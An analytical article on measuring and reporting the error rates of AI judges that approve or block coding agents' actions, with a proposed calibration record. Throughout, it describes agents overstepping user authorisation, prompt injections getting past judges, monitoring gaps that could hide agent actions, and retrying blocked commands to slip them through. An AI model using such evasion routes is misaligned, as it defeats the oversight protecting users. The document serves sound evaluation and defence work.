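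The judge must have done much worse on the added categories to pull the average down that far. It caught about 77% of those attacks if they made up 40% of the wider set, or about 54% if they made up 20%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the judge mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the cases may have had the wrong label. But a team that removes cases after seeing the judge's verdicts is likely to remove misses and keep successes, which raises recall even if the judge is no better. Grading the severity of each case before running the judge would avoid this.

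The 96.1% recall on MonitoringBench is measured per session, as the share of sessions in which the judge would have denied at least one action. A judge that caught only 66% of dangerous actions would reach 96% if each session had three of them and its errors were independent. Denying a harmless action would also count as catching the session. Under the same independence assumption, a judge that denied 0.9% of harmless actions would deny at least one in about 36% of sessions with 50 of them. The recall figure may be a good measure of whether the judge would raise an alarm at some point, but it doesn't show whether the dangerous action would have run.

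### How auto mode can miss 81% on one test

In AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clean up build artifacts. According to BestHub, each of these four tasks has 32 versions, which combine how precisely the user words the request (four levels), how much the action could affect (four levels) and how risky it is (two levels). The branch and job requests closely resemble incidents in Anthropic's own log.

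The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode blocked 27 of those 142, an end-to-end false negative rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8–87.4%). It blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

Many of the misses were actions the judge never saw. In 93 cases, or 36.8% of all actions, the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The published FNR of 70.3% and FPR of 31.9% on the 160 judged actions mean that the judge saw 91 dangerous actions and 69 harmless ones. Of the 93 unreviewed edits, 51 were therefore dangerous and 42 harmless, which doesn't fit BestHub's description of all 93 as false negatives.

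If *u* is the share of dangerous actions that never reach the judge and *m* is the judge's own FNR, the end-to-end FNR is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

Here *u* is 51 / 142, or 36%, and *m* is 64 / 91, or 70.3%, which gives an overall miss rate of 81%. Even with a perfect judge, the system would have missed 36% of the dangerous actions. The unreviewed edits raise the miss rate but lower the FPR, from 31.9% to 19.8%, because they add 42 harmless actions that the system couldn't block.

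Anthropic exempts edits inside a project because people can review them through version control. That works well for source code, but less well if another program acts on the edited file before anyone reviews it. The problem was worst in the artifact tasks, where the false negative rate reached 92.9%. The agent often edited files that recorded the system's state, because the command-line tool it expected wasn't available. Agents might make fewer such edits in a project with working tools, so 36% is not a good estimate for ordinary use.

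The judge's own FNR of 70.3% is harder to explain. Its Wilson interval runs from about 60% to 79%, far above the 9–30% for Anthropic's 52 actions, so the difference isn't due to chance. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the workload and say their results don't contradict Anthropic's. This is plausible because an overall miss rate is an average over easy and difficult cases. Suppose a judge misses 5% of blatant actions and 70% of actions where the user's consent is doubtful. Its FNR would be about 17% on a test set where 18% of the dangerous actions are doubtful, and 70% on a set where all of them are. The lower rate on Apollo's attacks is also unsurprising, because those attacks were deliberately malicious and Anthropic had strengthened the judge before measuring the 7%.

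The results also suggest that the judge relied more on signs of danger than on what the user had authorised. According to BestHub, the end-to-end FNR was 94.4% when the action affected a single object and 77.6% when it could affect everything connected with a support ticket, so the judge was most likely to miss a narrow action on the wrong object. The FPR rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

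The test covers only four kinds of work and ran Claude Code on only one model, Sonnet 4.6. The published interval may be too narrow, because it is about as wide as 142 unrelated actions would give, and these actions came from a smaller number of similar requests. Reasonable people could also disagree with some of the labels that Claude Opus and its human checkers gave to ambiguous actions. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap with Anthropic's figure, because roughly 58 of the 64 misses would have to be actions that the user had actually authorised to bring the FNR on judged actions down to about 17%.

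### Calls that a task doesn't need

Sharma and colleagues' Ajar has the agent propose particular tool calls and records whether the judge allows them. Most tests of attacks on agents instead record whether the attack succeeded. In those tests, if the agent ignores the malicious instruction, the attack fails however lenient the judge is, because the judge never has to decide anything.

The calls come from 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo. In one, a user asks the agent to read a notice from a landlord and adjust the rent payment, which should rise to 1,200. Auto mode allowed the agent to set that amount and blocked calls that set the payment to 0 or 0.01. Ajar also generates calls that read the wrong file, use tools the task doesn't need or carry out a planted attack.

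Each unneeded call has a weight *w* based on the harm it could do. A reversible action that affects only the user counts as 1, while an irreversible one that affects other people or money counts as 27. Ajar's main score, over-privilege leakage, is

sum of *w* for the unneeded calls allowed / sum of *w* for all unneeded calls.

Auto mode scored 0.30 (interval 0.26–0.34), while four other permission systems running on the same model scored between 0.08 and 0.11. Auto mode's score was close to the 0.36 scored by a simple rule that allows any call to a tool the task uses, with any arguments. Auto mode also allowed all the calls needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks, or about 13%. The other four systems did so for 3% to 8% of the attacks they faced.

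The 0.30 is not an FNR of 30%, because it also counts unneeded calls that Anthropic didn't design auto mode to block, such as checking an account balance for no reason. Counting every call equally raises the score to 0.54, so auto mode allowed many of these minor calls. But it refused only 1.3–2.5% of legitimate calls, while the other four systems refused between 5% and 32% of the same calls. It also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by only 3.4 percentage points. These results reflect a lenient operating point and don't necessarily mean that auto mode is worse at telling safe calls from dangerous ones.

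The set-up may have affected the scores too. Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, so Sharma and colleagues had to test it inside Claude Code, using the system prompt to instruct the agent to make each call. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as the user's permission. The results also leave out about 400 of the 3,551 calls because the agent didn't propose them. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest follow from rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote about what each task needs. The tasks involve banking, travel and office work, so the scores may not apply to coding.

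### When harm is counted by task

Wu and colleagues counted the tasks that ended in harm, not the dangerous actions the judge allowed. They kept auto mode's rules and two-stage design but used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Their results are therefore evidence about the design and don't give error rates for Anthropic's product.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent caused harm in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark. This rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's false negative rate of 17%, because its denominator includes tasks in which the agent would have done no harm anyway. Without a judge, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks. If the rate without a judge would have been the same in Claude Code, auto mode prevented about a quarter of the harm and missed about 75%. This estimate is rough because the agent without a judge ran in different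 software, and each system ran each task only once.

Auto mode did worse on tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tool overwrote a source file. Of 102 such tasks, 62.7% ended in harm. Auto mode blocked four of the 102 harmless versions (3.9%, interval 1.5–9.7%). A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the harmful and harmless versions used the same command.

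Wu and colleagues were testing their own competing system, so they had a reason to choose tasks that suited it, and they built the second set around effects that the command doesn't reveal. But their fairest comparison changed only one part of Claude Code, replacing auto mode's judge with Caper. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-effect tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, which other researchers had built.

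The evaluation excluded Codex because its default sandbox lets most of the harmful actions in these tasks run without review. An end-to-end test would have counted those actions as misses, while a test of Auto-review alone would have covered few actions.

### Tests that companies pay for

Trajectory Labs' evaluation has strengths that the academic tests lack. It tested the products as sold, using the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026. Anthropic had no access to the 72 scenarios, so it couldn't have tuned auto mode to them. Both products used the same browser tools, and Anthropic published the version numbers.

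But the zero is weak evidence that auto mode's judge works well. With auto mode off and no other safeguards in place, attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if three models each faced 720. A judge that allowed everything would have scored almost as well as auto mode, because the agents hardly ever obeyed the attackers. Anthropic describes the results as "a measurement of the underlying model".

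The Codex results are more informative about the safeguards because the agent was easier to attack. With Full Access, which turns off the sandbox and the judge, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. With Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded, about 31% of the Full Access rate. That 31% is far higher than the 0.7% miss rate OpenAI reports for prompt injections, but Trajectory Labs used different attacks, some of which may have succeeded without reaching the judge.

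Some of the conditions may have favoured Anthropic's product. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic notes that this could change the results. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. It is less clear which company benefited from Trajectory Labs developing the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the results. Such attacks might work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, which would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on the old one.

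The attacks Trajectory Labs used also weren't developed against auto mode itself. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation, because malicious software packages seemed hard for any such judge to detect. Less than three weeks later, he reported in another post (Willison, 2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode with Opus 5, which Rehberger claims works 80% of the time. One successful attack doesn't establish a general miss rate, but it shows that the bound of 0.4% or 4% applies only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs used.

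A company can also let outside evaluators work inside it. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* described a three-week test of this by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits. Each sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Ordinary tests of a judge's verdicts could easily miss both problems, because they only measure errors on actions that reach the judge.

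In exchange for this access, METR and Redwood accepted limits on what they could publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose the removed material on their own. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

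## What should a record of a judge's calibration contain?

METR and Redwood made their findings because OpenAI gave them internal access. Other outsiders can see only what a judge's maker publishes. Much of the doubt about the published error rates comes from missing details, such as how many cases a test contained or which model was judging. A calibration record supplies those details and states how someone set, tested and later changed the judge's threshold.

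There appears to be no standard form for a record of a judge's calibration, but medical researchers have long worked on a similar problem. A diagnostic test also sorts cases into positive and negative at a cut-off, and readers of a study need to know how the researchers chose it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist, developed after consulting more than 240 people. Many of its items apply to a judge with little change.

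### What the judge is and which actions it sees

The record should start with the exact model behind the judge, its reasoning setting, the information it receives and the full text of its prompt. Readers can then tell whether the published error rates apply to the judge they are using or to an earlier version. A model card, the summary a developer publishes with a model, isn't a substitute, because the same model has different error rates with a different prompt. If the judge's maker wants to keep part of the prompt private, it can publish a hash of that part, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single word, so that readers can detect changes without seeing the wording.

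A maker's record can cover only the default judge, because users can edit parts of the prompt. A team that adds its own rules to auto mode has a different judge and needs its own record. The command `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in force, including the team's changes. Claude Code ignores auto mode rules in a project's settings files, because a downloaded repository could otherwise add exceptions for itself. But it combines the organisation's rules with each developer's, so two colleagues may be running slightly different judges.

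The record should also list which actions reach the judge and which skip it, with the share of real traffic in each group. Without this, a reader can't tell which actions the error rates cover. OpenAI lists five kinds of request that go to Codex's judge, including blocked network requests, file edits outside the allowed folders and visits to new websites. Requests to let Codex operate another application on the user's screen still go to the user.

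A calibration record should separate verdicts that block an action from those that only attach a warning, because counting them together would overstate how many dangerous actions the judge prevents. In Anthropic's auto mode, the judge can stop an agent from handing part of its task to a second agent. The judge also reviews the second agent's actions once the results come back, but if it finds a problem then, the system only attaches a warning.

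Settings can change the error rates too. One Claude Code setting suspends users' allow rules for shell commands, so nearly all of those commands go to the judge. Many of the extra commands would be routine, such as `npm test`, so turning the setting on would probably lower the FPR on judged actions without any change to the judge.

The record also needs a definition of "dangerous", so that readers can check whether the actions the judge missed are ones they would want blocked. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps what the user wanted while trying to help, misunderstands what an action will affect, follows hidden instructions from an attacker, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode's judge on overstepping and misunderstanding because it had real examples of both.

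A definition written for another purpose may not fit a judge's record. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies published practices for handling incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies count only "uninstructed" actions as such incidents, and they treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed. A team that copied this definition would leave successful prompt injections out of its recorded misses, although OpenAI runs a separate test for them.

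### How and when someone chose the threshold

Researchers following STARD-AI should define each cut-off, explain why they chose it and say whether they fixed it in advance. This requirement appears in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy filled in for one medical study. The 2015 version of the checklist already included it, so it isn't specific to AI. That version is available from the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research.

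For a judge, this part of the record should name the person or team that chose the threshold and state how much worse they assumed a miss to be than a false positive. Readers can then decide whether they would make the same choice. A threshold based on a miss being 33 times as bad as a false positive might suit someone working on a prototype, but not someone whose agent can reach a production database. If the threshold is a sentence in a prompt, the record should include the other wordings the team tried and the error rates for each.

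The timing matters because a team that chooses a threshold after seeing the test results tends to choose one that scored well partly by chance. Suppose a team tries ten wordings on the same 52 dangerous actions, and every wording has a true FNR of 17%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would miss only about five actions on average, an apparent FNR of 10%. Real wordings would share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller. To judge the size of the effect, a reader has to know how many wordings the team tried and whether it tested the winner on new actions.

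Limits set in advance may still need a note if the sample size changes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), a test of AI models that review code changes, set two limits for a sample of 30 correct changes and kept them when the sample grew to 35. The paper discloses that this made both limits slightly more lenient as percentages.

### Labels, counts and repeated runs

For both the calibration set and the test set, the record should show where the actions came from, when the team collected them, who labelled them and by what rules. Readers can then check whether the two sets overlap and whether the actions resemble current traffic. The STARD-AI checklist also has an item on whether the people who established the right answers had seen the results of the test being evaluated. A labeller who knows that the judge blocked a command may be more inclined to call it dangerous,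 which would hide a false positive.

The checklist also covers unclear results, which for a judge include actions whose labels people disputed and actions on which the judge gave no verdict. Claude Code leaves actions without a verdict out of its list of recent denials, so a team that used only that list to measure disruption would underestimate it.

If a model did the labelling, the record should name it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Claude 5.5 models were both the reviewers under test and the graders that coded part of the results, and the paper warns that models can favour output like their own. When the researchers removed five cases whose reference answers came from reading the code instead of from a failing test, no share moved by more than two percentage points, but an apparent rise in one model's results from medium to high effort disappeared.

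The record should give the counts behind each percentage. OpenAI's recall of 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions could be 28 of 31 or 903 of 1,000, and Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many cases there were. The 95% Wilson interval would be about 75–97% for the smaller set and 88–92% for the larger.

The most useful format is a table with one row per slice and four counts in each row: harmless actions allowed, harmless actions blocked, dangerous actions allowed and dangerous actions blocked. Readers can calculate every error rate from these counts. If they also know the base rate of dangerous actions in their own traffic, they can estimate the judge's precision there.

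The record should state what each interval describes. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces NIST AI 800-3, a document on statistics for AI evaluation, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. If auto mode's judge always gave the same verdicts, its FNR on Anthropic's 52 overeager actions would be exactly nine in 52. The range of 9–30% calculated earlier is for overeager actions in general.

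The record should also include how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same action. NIST gives an example in which language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, but answered each question more consistently on one task than on the other. Two judges with an FNR of 17% could differ in the same way. One might miss the same 17 of 100 dangerous actions every time, so repeating a blocked command would never get it through. The other might miss each of the 100 on 17% of runs, so an agent could get a blocked command through by repeating it.

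Measuring a judge's flip rate takes many runs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* used 20 repeats with one model and could conclude only that the model's flip rate was below about 16%, the upper end of the Wilson interval for no flips in 20. By the same formula, an upper limit of 1% would take about 380 repeats without a flip.

### Failures, changes and outside checks

A list of known failures helps users decide which work to keep away from the judge. Each entry should describe the kind of action, give an example and say how many of the misses were of that kind. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Codex's judge into approving commands the user hadn't approved, but don't say how. They also warn that the judge isn't a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside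 the sandbox.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a useful model for the change log, the predetermined change control plan. Manufacturers can submit one if they expect to keep updating an AI-enabled medical device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan along with the device, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each planned change. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a law firm's summary of a related draft, adds that each change needs a rationale and that the manufacturer should define its criteria in advance. A plan with several changes should include a table that links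 each change to its tests.

A judge's maker could plan fixes for false positives in the same way. In the earlier example, a team raised a shared threshold to stop wrongful git blocks. If the team had first written down that misses must not rise by more than one in any slice, the change would have failed, because missed emails rose from three to nine. Raising the threshold for git alone would have passed. The log would then contain the reason for the change, the criterion, the counts for every slice before and after, and the decision.

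The plan can also list the events that require recalibration, such as a new judge model, a new agent or a shift in the mix of actions beyond a stated size, so that readers can tell when a record needs replacing.

The last field, on outside checks, should say who checked the judge, who paid them, what access they had and what they weren't free to publish. STARD-AI has similar items on funding and commercial interests. It also covers whether the test's outputs are stored and open to audit. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer by default, so a team can audit them. Claude Code can pass the exact input of each denied action to a script that the user supplies, but a log of denials leaves out the actions the judge wrongly allowed.

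The medical team that filled in the STARD-AI checklist left several items blank, including those on sample size, funding and stored outputs, but readers can notice such omissions more easily in a form than in a blog post.

### Which of these rules bind anyone?

None of these guidelines requires a company to publish a record just because it deploys a judge of agent actions. STARD-AI is for research on diagnostic tests. The FDA's plans are for medical devices, and even there, the FDA wrote in an earlier version of the guidance (2024) that it does not bind the agency or the public.

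NIST's documents are closer to the subject but voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) presents a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. The draft is meant for anyone who evaluates AI systems, including companies that only deploy them, so a team could follow it when testing a judge on labelled actions. It doesn't cover audits of live traffic. Another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing custom assessments of AI systems, including agents.

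International guidance doesn't cover the areas where judges of agent actions would fit. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes attacks on safeguards and tests of agents from its best practice document for automated evaluations, though it says many of the practices also apply to agents.

The strictest duties in the EU AI Act are for systems it classes as high-risk, which depends largely on a system's purpose. Once those duties apply, providers will have to state accuracy metrics in the instructions for use and keep technical documentation. The duties probably don't cover a judge that vets an ordinary coding agent's actions, but they could cover one inside a system that screens job applicants.

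### Auto mode's record, filled in

The table gives the record for the version of auto mode's judge that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the last version for which Anthropic has published both an FPR and an FNR. The entries come from Anthropic's own documents.

| Field | Public | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two stages, user messages and tool calls only | Full wording of the fixed part of the prompt, and the rules in force during the tests |
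| Actions judged | Everything except read-only tools, edits inside the project and actions that a user's rule allows | Share of real actions that skip the judge |
| Meaning of "dangerous" | More than twenty block rules, and anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised | Severity of each test case |
| Threshold | First stage told to "err on the side of blocking" and tuned on the overeager test set | Who chose it, the costs assumed and the number of wordings tried |
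| Data and labels | Three test sets, with their general sources | Dates, labellers and how Anthropic knew that the employees' actions were harmless |
| Results | FPR or FNR and number of cases for each set, by stage | Exact counts, intervals and slices |
| Repeated runs | Nothing | How often verdicts change |
| Known failures | The judge sees the danger but stretches the user's consent to cover it | Number of misses of each kind |
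| Change log | Release notes for some rule changes | Effect of each change on error rates |
| Recalibration triggers | Nothing | All |
| Outside checks | None reported for these figures | Whether anyone outside Anthropic checked the labels |

Anthropic could fill in many of the blanks without running a new test, since it presumably knows the dates, the counts and the number of wordings it tried. Measuring how often verdicts change would take little computation. Running the judge 20 times on each of the 52 overeager actions would require 1,040 judgements, about a tenth of the number used to calculate the FPR.

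Anyone with Claude Code can also follow part of the change log. The command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the built-in rules, which Anthropic updates between releases. A user who saves the output after every update can see which rules changed, but not why they changed or what effect the changes had. Another command, `claude auto-mode critique`, has a model look for custom rules that are ambiguous or likely to cause false positives. Its advice may help a team write better rules, but the command doesn't measure anything.

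A record for Codex would have different gaps. The judge's code and default policy are open source, so outsiders can read its instructions, whereas Anthropic only describes its own. Outsiders can also see past changes, which is how we know that the first version's cut-off was 80. But the number of cases in each test is unpublished, so that entry would be blank. Trębacz and colleagues say that good oversight of agents will need "community scrutiny", and publishing those numbers would make scrutiny much easier.

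### Objections to publishing

If a record shows a high miss rate for one kind of action, attackers who read it will know which kind to try. Suppose a judge misses 40% of attacks in one category and 2% in each of nine others. Without the record, an attacker could find the weak category by making ten attempts in each category on their own copy of the product. They would expect about four successes in the weak category and almost none in any other. Auto mode is available to all Claude Code users, so keeping the record secret would only force this attacker to make 100 attempts. That is a small obstacle, although the company might notice the attempts and respond.

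Specific commands that got past the judge are riskier to publish, because an attacker can copy them. A maker could publish the counts for each slice and a general description of each failure, and show the commands only to auditors. If the maker was still fixing a weakness in one slice, it could delay publishing that slice's row and disclose the delay.

Confidential testing of this kind already exists for AI models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings. These evaluations test for national security risks, so they wouldn't measure how often a judge blocks harmless commands, but an auditor could work under similar terms. The public would have to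 trust the auditor's summary, as it does with METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI.

Auditors could also keep the test actions secret. If a maker published its test set, developers might train later judges on it, and good results on it would mean little. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026), though it begins with models that interpret images.

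Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' commands, which can contain passwords, customer names and unreleased code, but a weaker reason to withhold counts. Reporting that the judge blocked 40 harmless Git commands out of 10,000 reveals nothing about any user. A slice with only one or two cases might identify an incident, so the maker could merge that slice with another.

Readers can't check the labels behind such counts, but an auditor working inside the company could do so quickly. In Anthropic's tests, the 0.4% FPR and the 17% FNR depend almost entirely on the labels of about 40 blocked employee actions and 52 overeager actions. Correcting a few labels among the roughly 9,960 employee actions that the judge allowed would barely change the FPR, so rereading about 92 actions would be enough to check both figures. Finding out whether the 52 overeager actions are typical of what agents attempt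 would take much more work.

Records also go out of date because auto mode's rules change between releases. Version numbers let readers see that a record describes an older judge, but a maker that had to repeat every test after each small edit might stop publishing records or stop fixing problems. The FDA's approach suggests a way to reduce this retesting. After a minor edit to one rule, the maker could rerun a fixed set of labelled actions and add one line to the log. A new judge model would require a complete new record, with fresh actions and a newly chosen threshold. The old record would still be worth keeping so that readers could check whether the new judge makes fewer errors.
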